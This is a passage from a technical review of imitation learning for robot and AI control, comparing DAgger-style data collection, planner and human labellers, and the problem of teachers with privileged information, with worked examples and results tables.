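The trial with ten people showed that human teachers face a different difficulty when they label the learner's own runs. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), a pilot supplied steering commands while the current learner flew a real drone among trees. The pilot could easily tell whether to go left or right but struggled to judge how sharply to turn, because the drone did not respond to the pilot's commands. The problem grew with speed, and replaying the video more slowly helped.

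To avoid crashes, the drone trial collected only a safer subset of the states that DAgger requires. According to the paper, DAgger's guarantee still holds if training can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

*RaC* (2025) asks people to intervene with both recoveries, which show the robot how to return to a state where it was doing well, and corrections, which guide it through the task. Recoveries make efficient use of existing data because they teach the robot to return to states it can already handle.

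The researchers tested this on a two-armed robot that had to hang a shirt, seal an airtight lid and pack a takeaway box. The learners succeeded more often, and improved faster with more data, than learners trained on full demonstrations or on interventions in the style of HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. The comparison with HG-DAgger is more informative, because a person intervenes in both methods and the main difference is what the person then does. However, the procedure changes both the labels and the states, so the result supports the procedure as a whole and doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

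### An off-road car with equal numbers of labels

Pan and colleagues avoided the problems of human labels by using an MPC planner as the expert. Their one-fifth-scale car is a metre long and weighs 22 kilograms. It had to drive for one minute at a target speed of 7.5 metres per second around an oval dirt track about three metres wide. The planner used satellite positioning and inertial sensors that cost more than $6,000. The learner, a network with about 10 million weights, had only a camera and wheel-speed sensors, which cost less than $500.

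For plain supervised learning, the planner drove while the program recorded its commands 50 times a second, producing 3,000 labels per minute. For DAgger, the researchers started with the first 3,000 labels and added three one-minute rounds, in which the planner chose 60%, then 36%, then about 20% of the actions and labelled every state. The table shows the average share of the minute that each network completed without crashing, and its average speed, over three tests.

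| Labels | Planner drove throughout | Planner and learner shared the driving after the first 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100% at 5.0 m/s | Not applicable |
| 6,000 | 51% at 6.0 m/s | 100% at 6.0 m/s |
| 9,000 | 53% at 5.8 m/s | 100% at 5.9 m/s |
| 12,000 | 69% at 6.0 m/s | 100% at 6.1 m/s |

The DAgger network completed every test after training on 6,000 labels, while the supervised network still crashed after training on 12,000. The learner chose only about a fifth of the actions taken while those 6,000 labels were collected, so a fairly small share of imperfect driving was enough.

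The supervised network with 3,000 labels also completed its tests, but only by driving about a metre per second slower than the planner. It had learned steering better than throttle control. With more data, the supervised networks reached the planner's speed, and at that speed their steering errors caused crashes. Completion rates are therefore comparable only between networks that drive equally fast, as those in the lower three rows do.

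This is the most direct physical evidence that the executed policy matters, because the planner, the network and the number of labels were the same. Its main weakness is its small size. Pan and colleagues appear to have trained only one network per setting, and three tests cannot measure a crash rate precisely. The DAgger network may also have had more training updates, since it was trained in several phases. Lighting and the dirt surface also changed between runs.

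People stopped any run that was about to crash, and the researchers left those runs out of the data. The learner therefore received no labels from the most dangerous runs, much like the drone in the forest, and improved by learning from milder mistakes.

Pan and colleagues also adapt DAgger's guarantee to continuous commands. They measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's, instead of counting any difference as a disagreement:

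J(π) ≤ J(π*) + C × Σ E‖u − u*‖

The sum is over the T steps, with errors measured in the states that the learner visits. C measures recoverability: it is the most that later costs can rise per unit of error in one action if the expert acts from then on. For an expert that recovers quickly, C does not grow with T. If the errors are measured in the expert's states instead, the corresponding constant assumes that the learner acts from then on, and it can be of order T.

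Pan and colleagues argue for DAgger when the expert is an algorithm, but they expect that it may be no better than plain supervised learning when humans provide the labels.

### Labels for states the aircraft has not visited

The tube method of Tagliabue and How obtains corrective labels while the planner flies well throughout. It resembles the altered camera images, but takes both the states and the labels from control theory. The planner first needs a limit on the disturbances that the aircraft may meet, such as the strongest expected wind. It then calculates a safe plan of states x̄ and actions ū that keeps a margin from every obstacle and motor limit. A simple feedback rule handles departures from the plan:

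u = ū + K(x − x̄)

K is a fixed matrix that converts a deviation in the state into a correction. If the model is linear and the disturbances stay within their limit, this correction keeps the aircraft inside a sequence of regions around the plan, called the tube.

The same rule gives a label for any state in the tube. The program picks a state x⁺ near the plan, substitutes it for x in the formula, and stores the resulting action, without moving the aircraft or solving another planning problem. This action steers the aircraft back to the existing plan, so it may differ slightly from the one the full planner would compute from x⁺.

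For example, suppose gusts can shift the state of the one-variable machine that starts at zero by up to 0.1 per step. The optimal gain of 1.2 removes each shift one step later, so the state always stays between −0.1 and 0.1, which is the tube. The planned state and action are both zero, but at x = 0.1 the feedback rule gives u = −0.12. Only a gain of 1.2 fits that pair, even though the machine never left zero.

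The quadrotor model for following a path has eight state variables, and the program approximates the tube by a box in eight dimensions. At each time step, the program takes the centre of each of the box's 16 faces as an extra state. A seven-second flight with 70 time steps yields 70 labels from the planner and 1,120 from the formula.

A flip needs a more elaborate version because the feedback rule is itself an MPC problem. Solving it for every extra state would take too long, so the program solves it once per time step and calculates how the first action would change if the state changed slightly. This calculation takes about 2.3 milliseconds, roughly a third of the time for a full solution, and the program can reuse the result for many nearby states. The error in these approximate labels can grow with the square of the distance from the visited state. Tagliabue and How therefore discard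 the generated data after the first round of training and refine the network on further flights with exact labels.

Simulations isolated the effect of coverage. The network had to fly a figure of eight in wind with a force of 25% to 30% of the aircraft's weight. The training flights had no wind, except where noted in the table. A flight counts as a success if the aircraft stayed within its state limits throughout.

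| Training data | Success in wind |
|---|---|
| Planner's flights only | 0.0% |
| Planner's flights, plus 16 labels per step from a region 5% the size of the tube's cross-section | 53.5% |
| Planner's flights, plus 16 labels per step from the faces of the whole tube | 99.9% |
| DAgger | 97.6% |
| Planner's flights under random disturbances | 98.7% |

The methods in the second and third rows add the same number of extra labels per step and calculate them by the same rule. They differ mainly in how far the extra states lie from the path, and the full method's wider spread nearly doubled the success rate. The narrower method also had more demonstrations, since the researchers measured its success after 20 to 30 and that of the full method after 1 to 11. Wind caused part of the distribution shift, so the result concerns robustness to outside disturbances as well as to the learner's own mistakes.

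Adding random disturbances to the planner's flights worked nearly as well in the end, but it took 15 demonstrations to first reach a perfect average, whereas the tube method took one. Using 256 extra labels per step, taken from the corners of the box, increased training time from 3.8 seconds to 114.

On the real quadrotor, Tagliabue and How compared a network trained on one simulated demonstration plus tube labels with networks trained by DAgger on 10 or 20 demonstrations under random disturbances. The tests included a hanging load, a drag surface and wind of up to 10 metres per second. The two methods followed the planner's flights about equally closely. The tube network was closer in 5 of the 12 measurements, level in 1 and further away in 6, and the difference was never more than four centimetres. This is a fair comparison of how many demonstration flights each method needs, but it doesn't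 isolate the effect of the state distribution, because the methods also differ in the source of their labels and the number of labels per flight, and they flew no network trained by plain supervised learning.

The researchers also collected data on the real aircraft by having the planner fly a circle once in the laboratory. A network trained on that flight and its tube labels then flew the circle with a drag board or a hanging load attached. For the flip, a network trained on two simulated demonstrations succeeded in all five attempts. It succeeded three more times with each of two attachments, after the researchers adjusted the aircraft's attitude controller. In simulation, DAgger with random disturbances needed about 60 demonstrations to perform the flip reliably in still air and more than 100 in wind.

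### Learners that train in simulation and fly outside it

In most recent systems, the learner makes its mistakes in a simulator. In *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) trained a network to fly a drone through loops, barrel rolls and a backwards loop called a Matty Flip, with accelerations of up to three times gravity. An MPC planner with access to the exact simulated state supplied the labels. The network received inertial measurements, the desired path, and the movements of distinctive points in the camera image.

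As in SafeDAgger, the executed policy uses the learner's command only if it is close enough to the planner's. The permitted difference doubles after every 30 flights, reaching 16 times its original size in the fifth and last round. The policy also takes a random action 30% of the time to widen the coverage. The final data set came from 150 simulated flights.

The finished network then flew a real quadrotor without further training. It completed all 10 attempts at each of the three manoeuvres, and the safety pilot never had to step in. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. The study's controlled comparisons concern the network's inputs. In simulation, for example, a version that used raw images failed every time the background changed, while the version that used moving points kept succeeding. Kaufmann and colleagues did not train a network on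 the planner's undisturbed flights, so the trial shows that the training method works but not which part of the executed policy was necessary.

*RAPTOR* extends the approach to many aircraft. It generates 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different physical properties, trains a separate teacher for each by reinforcement learning, and then trains a single network with 2,084 weights to imitate all the teachers. The network receives no description of the aircraft it is flying, so it has to infer how the aircraft handles from its response to earlier commands.

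It flew 10 real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, including one with a flexible frame. The researchers also changed propellers, created wind and hit an aircraft with a tool during flight. A learner of this kind probably especially needs to fly during training, because its evidence about the aircraft comes from its own commands. The real flights do not test this, since none used a network trained only on the teachers' flights.

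*GuideWalk* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-part teacher for a humanoid robot. A conventional planner chooses a walking speed and turning rate that avoid obstacles, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning converts these into joint movements on stairs, slopes and narrow bridges. The learner acts in 2,048 simulated environments at once, and the teacher labels the states the learner reaches.

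Han and colleagues had to change their planner before it could label the states a learner reaches by mistake. The standard version forbids any movement that comes too close to an obstacle, so it may find no permitted movement if the robot is already too close. They replaced the ban with a penalty, which lets the planner return a command that leads the robot away. A controller that works well on its own may therefore be unable to label bad states. The learner continues with reinforcement learning after imitation, so the final robot's performance does not reflect the imitation data alone.

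### Controlled comparisons and working recipes

The table separates trials whose results can be attributed to how the data were collected from trials that only show a complete system working.

| Trial | Who acted during collection | Who labelled | Amount of data | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laskey and colleagues, grasping | A person, with or without noise | The same person | 40 demonstrations per network | Controlled, though label quality may differ |
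| Pan and colleagues, off-road car | Planner, or planner and learner in turn | Planner | Up to 12,000 labels, or four minutes | Controlled, but with few tests |
| Tagliabue and How, path following | Planner alone, or planner and then learner under disturbances | Planner, with the feedback rule for extra states | 1 demonstration against 10 or 20 | Controlled comparison of two whole recipes |
| *RaC*, two-armed tasks | Learner, with a person taking over | The person | Three tasks | Comparison of whole collection procedures |
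| Kaufmann and colleagues, acrobatics | Learner, planner and random actions | Planner | 150 simulated flights | Working recipe |
| *RAPTOR*, ten quadrotors | Teachers at first, then the learner | 1,000 trained teachers | 1,000 simulated aircraft | Working recipe |
| Han and colleagues, humanoid | Learner | Planner and walking controller | 2,048 parallel simulations | Working recipe |

### Wear, labour and measurement

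The method that needs the fewest labels may not use the fewest resources on a real machine. Gao and colleagues point out that real attempts consume time, equipment and energy, and often need people to supervise them or reset the scene. Pan and colleagues warn that one poor decision by their off-road car can cause damage that takes weeks to repair. They lined the track with soft plastic tubes and kept a remote stop button, but crashes shifted the tubes, which changed the track for later runs. An extra minute of undisturbed expert driving is much easier and safer to collect, so DAgger's advantage per label matters only if the supervised learner cannot catch up with more data. On the dirt track, the supervised learner had not caught up after four minutes.

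Human effort limits the other methods. In the grasping trial, each person gave 100 demonstrations so that the researchers could compare three networks. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) consider disturbed human demonstrations very laborious because a person has to cover a wide range of situations and disturbances. Their experiments use only simulated robots, so they do not measure this effort. A fair estimate would also account for the ordinary demonstrations that noise makes unnecessary.

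Computed teachers avoid this labour but require more measurement and modelling. The car's planner needed its expensive sensors throughout data collection and a model of the car learned from 30 minutes of driving. The tube method needs a model, a measured state and a credible limit on disturbances. If the real wind exceeds that limit, the aircraft can leave the region for which the program generated labels.

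A simulator provides the exact state directly, but engineers have to build one that is realistic enough. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Training RAPTOR's teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop, and imitation took another 1.9 hours. Training the humanoid, including its walking teacher, took 37.7 hours on one graphics processor.

An adaptive teacher like PLATO's would be most useful where a planner has good measurements, no simulator is realistic enough, and crashes are expensive. The off-road car fits fairly well, but Pan and colleagues treated their planner as one they could not adapt to the learner. Tagliabue and How, who group PLATO with guided policy search, list no agile flights on real hardware for those methods. No later physical trial of PLATO's teacher appears to exist, so the evidence that it trains better controllers still comes from simulation.

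## When the optimal action is the wrong label

Han and colleagues had to change their planner because it found no solution in some of the states that a humanoid reaches by mistake. Even when a planner finds a correct solution in every state, the learner may be unable to reproduce it. Teachers often receive information that the learner will lack, such as a map, an exact position or knowledge of future events, and their best actions may depend on it. Labelling more states does not solve this problem, because the learner still lacks the information that the labels depend on.

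### An obstacle with one open side

Suppose a quadrotor flies towards a wide pillar. A wall joins the pillar on either the left or the right, so the quadrotor can pass only on the other side. The teacher has a map that shows which side is open. The learner has a camera that shows the gap only if the quadrotor slows down and turns. If the two layouts are equally common, the camera images in front of the pillar are the same, but half are labelled −1 (left) and half +1 (right).

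A learner that minimizes squared error chooses the output a that minimizes

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The average loss is lowest at a = 0, which flies the quadrotor straight into the pillar. The loss there is still 1, and more labels or a larger network would not reduce it.

Suppose passing on the open side carries no penalty, slowing down to look carries a penalty of 1, and crashing carries a penalty of 10. The teacher's penalty is 0, and that of a learner that predicts a single command is 10. A learner that predicts probabilities instead would give each side 50%. If it picked a side once and kept to it, its expected penalty would be 5. Slowing down first would reduce the penalty to 1, but the teacher doesn't need to look, so that action never appears as a label.

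DAgger and an adaptive teacher like PLATO's would record the same contradictory labels in every new state from which the gap is hidden. Some new states might happen to reveal the gap. The learner can learn from the labels there to steer through a gap it can see, but no label teaches it to seek out such a state.

The general rule for squared error splits the learner's loss into two parts. If o is the learner's observation and π(o) its action, then

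E(u* − π(o))² = E[ Var(u* | o) ] + E( E[u* | o] − π(o) )²

The first part is the variation among optimal labels that share an observation. It does not depend on the learner, so better fitting reduces only the second part. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for the KL divergence and calls the first part the observation residual.

### The imitation gap

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "imitation gap" for the difference between a teacher's policy and the policy that a learner with less information obtains by imitating it. The paper proves that, even with a perfect fit, the learner's action probabilities for each observation are the teacher's probabilities averaged over all the states that produce that observation, weighted by how often each state occurs in the training data.

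One example is a corridor with positions from −N to N. The learner starts in the middle, and the goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the learner sees only i cells in each direction. A sensible learner would walk toward one end and turn back if it saw that the goal was not there, which takes 2N − i steps on average. The imitator steps left or right at random until it sees an end, which takes (N − i)² steps on average, and then walks to the goal. With N = 11 and i = 1, the teacher needs 11 steps, the sensible learner averages 21 and the imitator averages 111.

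In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the learner could see, and trained 25 learners for each combination. Learners did better when the teacher's range of view was closer to their own, so a teacher that sees less can be better to copy than one that sees more.

Their PoisonedDoors task makes imitation worse than doing nothing. The learner faces N doors. Door 1 has a reward of 1 behind it, but opens only with a long code that is the same in every run. The other doors open freely. One of them, chosen at random for each run, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it at once. A learner that copies the teacher picks among the free doors at random, with an expected reward of

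−2(N − 3)/(N − 1)

or about −0.67 with four doors. The best policy without the teacher's knowledge is to enter the code every time and earn 1.

### Imitating only where the labels are reproducible

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, combines imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries out actions and adjusts to the rewards. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using the learner's observations. Where this policy can predict the teacher's action, the main learner imitates. Elsewhere it learns mostly from reward. The loss in state s is

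w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reward-based loss

with w(s) = exp(−α D), where D is the KL divergence between the teacher and the auxiliary policy and α is a constant. In front of the pillar, the teacher is certain and the auxiliary policy gives each side 50%, so D is ln 2, or 0.69. With α = 5, imitation gets a weight of only 3%. Once the gap is visible, D is close to zero and the weight is close to 1.

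The table gives the rewards that Weihs and colleagues report for each family of methods. In the lava tasks, the learner must cross a grid without stepping into lava, and the maximum reward is 1. The tasks in the last two columns include a light switch, and the teacher gives the shortest path whether or not the light is on.

| Method | PoisonedDoors | Lava, basic | Lava, faulty switch | Lava, single switch |
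|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Imitation | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Imitation works well on the basic lava task but fails when the learner must do something its teacher does not need to do. Adding reinforcement learning in the usual ways barely helps. In PoisonedDoors, a learner that starts with imitation must unlearn its habit of opening the free doors and then find a long code by chance. ADVISOR probably succeeds there because the code never changes, so the learner can reproduce the teacher's labels for the digits even though it can't reproduce the labels for the choice of door.

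The advantage was smaller in realistic simulated buildings. When the learner had to reach a given point, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of runs, reinforcement learning in 79.0% and imitation in 76.7%. When it had to find a named type of object, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better than ADVISOR (31.6% against 29.9%), and imitation succeeded in 13.6% of runs.

ADVISOR needs a reward, and its learner must act during training, so it loses the safety of keeping the teacher in control. It also lowers the weight on imitation wherever the auxiliary policy is merely undertrained, even though imitation would be the right method there.

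### Coaching and the cost of an easier label

He and colleagues change the labels instead. They identify two reasons why an optimal teacher may be hard to imitate: the learner's set of possible policies may be too limited, or the learner may lack information. Their coach replaces the optimal action with a "hope action", which is the action a that maximizes

λ × score(s, a) − L(s, a)

score(s, a) measures how strongly the current learner favours action a, and L(s, a) is the action's loss. The weight λ is 0 in the first round and 1 in the second, then shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) each round.

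Suppose the optimal action has a loss of 0 and the learner gives it a probability of 0.2, while another action has a loss of 0.1 and a probability of 0.6. In the second round, the two actions score 0.2 and 0.5, so the coach recommends the suboptimal action. If the learner's probabilities stay the same, the coach recommends that action again in the third round and switches to the optimal one in the fourth, when λ has fallen to about 0.14.

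The formula also limits the extra loss from an easier label to λ times the difference between the learner's scores for that label and for the optimal action. If the scores are probabilities, the extra loss at that step is at most λ. The limit does not cover later consequences unless L includes them.

He et al. prove a bound like DAgger's, but measure the learner's error against the coach's labels instead of the optimal ones. The coach's labels are easier to fit, so this error can be smaller. But once λ is small enough, the two sets of labels are identical, and the early rounds count for less and less in the average. The theorem can therefore guarantee a smoother start but not a lower error in the long run.

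He and colleagues tested coaching and DAgger on a task where the teacher clearly knows more than the learner. The learner chooses which measurements to buy, one at a time, before a fixed program classifies an example. The teacher already knows the correct class and can pick a measurement that points to it, but at the start all examples look nearly alike to the learner. On a data set of handwritten digits, DAgger improved sharply in the second round, while coaching improved more gradually and ended higher. Coaching also earned more reward than DAgger in almost all settings on three data sets. Both performed far worse than the teacher, which He and colleagues attribute to the learner's limited set of policies. In the simulated flights, coaching did worse than PLATO, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels.

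Coaching would not help the quadrotor at the pillar. The coach can favour an easier action only if the learner already leans towards it. After the first round, the learner has seen only "left" and "right", so it gives almost no probability to slowing down. The coach's loss is also based on what the teacher knows, so it penalises looking as unnecessary.

### A teacher that learns what its learner can copy

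*Student-Informed Teacher Training* addresses the problem during the teacher's training. The teacher is a network trained by reinforcement learning with full information, and the learner is a second network that works from camera images. A penalty for actions that differ from the learner's pushes the teacher toward a way of doing the task that the learner can copy.

Calculating the penalty directly would require a camera image for every simulated step, which is slow. The researchers therefore train a third network, the proxy, which receives the teacher's information and predicts what the learner would do. MPC-guided policy search used a linear approximation for the same purpose. Training repeats three phases:

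1. The teacher acts in many simulations. At each step, the program subtracts λ₁ times the KL divergence between the teacher and the proxy from the reward. It produces camera images for only some of the simulations.
2. The program updates the teacher to earn more of this reduced reward. It also adds λ₂ times the same divergence to the training loss, which pulls the teacher's actions directly towards the proxy's.
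3. Using the steps that have images, the program trains the learner to match the teacher and the proxy to match the learner.

The first penalty makes the teacher avoid whole regions where its actions differ from the learner's, because reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account. The second changes the teacher's action in the states it does visit. All three networks share their final layer, which turns internal features into actions and is trained only on the teacher's task reward.

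If the teacher swerves by 1 at the pillar while the proxy predicts 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence between them is 2. When λ₁ is above 0.5, the penalty is larger than what the teacher loses by slowing down to look, so it does better by looking first in both layouts. The label in front of the pillar is then always "slow down", which the learner can copy, and after that the teacher and learner can both see the gap.

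In one maze experiment, the teacher could distinguish a safe path from lava, while the learner saw both as occupied cells. An ordinary teacher walked through the maze, and learners trained by plain supervised learning or DAgger could not follow it. The penalized teacher gave up the rewards along the path and walked around the maze, and its learner reached the goal in every test.

The other two tasks used camera images. In one, a simulated quadrotor had to avoid four pillars using a camera that showed only part of its surroundings. In the other, a robot arm had to open a drawer without blocking the camera's view of the handle. Every method had the same number of images and simulated steps, counting those used to train the teacher.

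| Method | Quadrotor, success | Drawer, success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain supervised learning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Best of three other published methods | 35% | 63% |
| Shared final layer, teacher not adapted | 38% | 61% |
| Shared final layer, teacher adapted | 46% | 88% |

The ordinary teachers succeeded in more than 98% of flights and opened the drawer every time, so the learners' failures came from imitation. DAgger's small gain on the quadrotor shows that training on the learner's own states helps little when an obstacle is outside the camera's view. The adapted teacher learned to point the camera where it was flying. Its learner pointed the camera an average of 32 degrees away from the direction of flight, compared with 63 degrees without adaptation and 79 with DAgger.

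On the quadrotor, adapting the teacher added 8 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between the three training runs. Most of the improvement over DAgger came from the rest of the design, including the shared layer. On the drawer task, adapting the teacher added 27 points over five runs, which is stronger evidence that it helps. In that task, the direct pull on the teacher's actions gave 74% without the reward penalty, while the reward penalty alone gave 47%, with large differences between runs.

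*Student-Informed Teacher Training* and PLATO both penalize a teacher for differing from its learner, so the teacher compromises between the optimal action and what the learner would do. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* has the learner copy this compromise, while PLATO trains it on the optimal action. PLATO's labels are better if the learner can reproduce them, since copying a compromise would teach it to fly worse than it could. If the learner cannot reproduce them, an action that is sub-optimal for the teacher may be the best one available to the learner. PLATO's penalty also covers only the current step, so its teacher would not learn to avoid regions that lead to later disagreements with the learner.

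Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, object that the penalty changes the task's objective and that its weight is sensitive and differs between tasks. On the drawer task, however, success was between 77% and 95% for four values of the weight λ₁, so it was not sensitive there. *RAIL* instead limits what the teacher can use, by training it on a summary that keeps the information common to the teacher's and learner's observations and suppresses the rest. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) also hides the teacher's private information this way.

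### An expert that knows the future

A scheduling experiment separates the effects of poor coverage and unsuitable labels more clearly than the robot tasks do. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) describes a small network trained to assign patients to four physicians as they call a clinic. About 100 patients call per day, and the urgent ones tend to call late. The penalty for turning away a patient is 200 if the patient is urgent and 50 otherwise, so the network has to decide how much capacity to keep free.

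The experiment compared three kinds of expert. One knows all of the day's calls in advance. A second plans for a single scenario without knowing the future. The third samples 5, 15 or 30 possible futures and chooses an action that works well across them. The table shows the trained networks' average cost per day, with training time in brackets. Each training run was limited to 4,000 simulated days, and the best DAgger networks, shown here, appeared after 2,800 to 3,910 days.

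| Expert | Plain supervised learning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the future | 2,137 (0.5 hours) | 1,957 (13.5 hours) |
| One scenario | 1,962 (1 hour) | 1,943 (18.3 hours) |
| 5 sampled futures | 1,758 (3.8 hours) | 1,748 (17.0 hours) |
| 15 sampled futures | 1,695 (12.1 hours) | 1,694 (25.8 hours) |
| 30 sampled futures | 1,679 (23.7 hours) | 1,674 (45.2 hours) |

The expert that knows the future produced the worst learner, even though its cost is only 1,299 when it makes the decisions itself, against 1,647 for the expert with 30 sampled futures. It knows how many urgent patients are still to call, so it can fill the schedule exactly, but the learner has no way to tell when this is safe. After plain supervised learning, the network that copied this expert turned away 15% of urgent patients, compared with 6% for the network that copied the expert with 30 sampled futures.

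DAgger reduced the cost by about 8% when the expert knew the future and by less than 1% with the other experts. Gawas and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrower set of states that this expert covers in its own runs. When the learner acts, the expert has to plan again from worse positions, which makes its labels more varied and closer to those of the one-scenario expert. The less informed experts already visited most of the states their learners would meet.

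The gain of 180 is roughly what better coverage could fix. The labels account for most of the remaining difference of 283 from the best network. Copying the expert with five sampled futures, without interaction, gave a lower cost than DAgger with the all-knowing expert and took less than a third of the time.

The experiment covers one artificial scheduling problem. The DAgger figures also come from the network that did best on validation data out of 400, while plain supervised learning produced only one network, so the gains below 1% may partly reflect this selection.

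### Language models that label their own answers

Many language models now learn from a copy of themselves that has extra information. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a copy that is also given the solution assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in that answer. The model then trains to match these probabilities. As in DAgger, the learner's own outputs determine the states, and a teacher with more information labels them.

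*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) found that giving the teacher extra information can harm the student. A small model that reasons at length before answering scored 37.2% on three mathematics competitions. Its score rose to 39.2% after training with a larger teacher that saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher also saw a worked solution. When the informed teacher was a copy of the model itself, the score was 30.8%. The informed teachers discouraged words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning. The harm appeared mainly when the models could write long answers.

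Dai and colleagues report a similar effect with images, where the teacher sees an enlarged view of the relevant detail. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, while models trained by four methods with this kind of teacher used it on only 7% to 59% of questions.

Higher scores do not prove that a model learned the extra information. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) reports that a model's average score rose from 35.6% to 59.5% with the correct solutions, but to 67.6% with solutions to other problems.

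Some teachers now learn jointly with the learner. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao, 2026) rewards the teacher for correct answers and penalizes it for departing from the learner. The paper's analysis favours labels that lead to good results when the learner, rather than the teacher, continues from them. The method scored 72.1% on a mathematics test, against 61.2% with an ordinary informed copy as the teacher and 68.4% with reinforcement learning alone. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) also keeps the teacher close to the learner, but trains the learner on the teacher's answers, and scored 42.3% in the same comparison. On a tool-use test, the method of Ardywibowo and colleagues scored only 51.9%, below the 62.2% of reinforcement learning. Rewarding the learner directly as well raised the score to 72.1%.

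### When the optimal label is still right

The optimal label is safe to copy if the learner can observe what the label depends on and can represent the rule that connects the two. Mammadov and colleagues make the first condition precise by requiring that, given the learner's observation, nothing else the teacher observes changes the teacher's action. The teacher and learner do not need the same sensors. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, gives the example of a driving teacher that receives the exact layout of the road. A learner with a camera can copy this teacher because it can recover the layout from the image. If the learner has a memory, earlier observations may also supply information that the current one lacks.

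The first condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose the learner in the one-variable machine reads x through a noisy sensor, and let o be its readings so far. The expected cost of the next state is E[(1.2x + u)² | o], which is smallest at

u = −1.2 E[x | o]

The optimal labels −1.2x for the same readings average to exactly this number, so fitting by squared error gives the learner its best action, even though it cannot reproduce any individual label. Averaging fails at the pillar because the action between two good ones is bad, and because slowing down would give the learner better information. The average also depends on which states produced those readings, so the policy executed during training still matters.

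If only the second condition fails, a larger or better-designed network can make the optimal labels right again. The learner in the heavy region had all the information it needed but could represent only one linear rule. Missing information requires a different remedy, such as another sensor, a memory, a reward or a teacher that does not depend on information the learner cannot get. An engineer can check for missing information by training a test network on the teacher's inputs. If the test network fits the labels well and the learner does not, missing information is the likely cause. The reverse result is less informative, because the teacher's inputs may be harder to learn from, as Kahn and colleagues concluded for their quadrotor.
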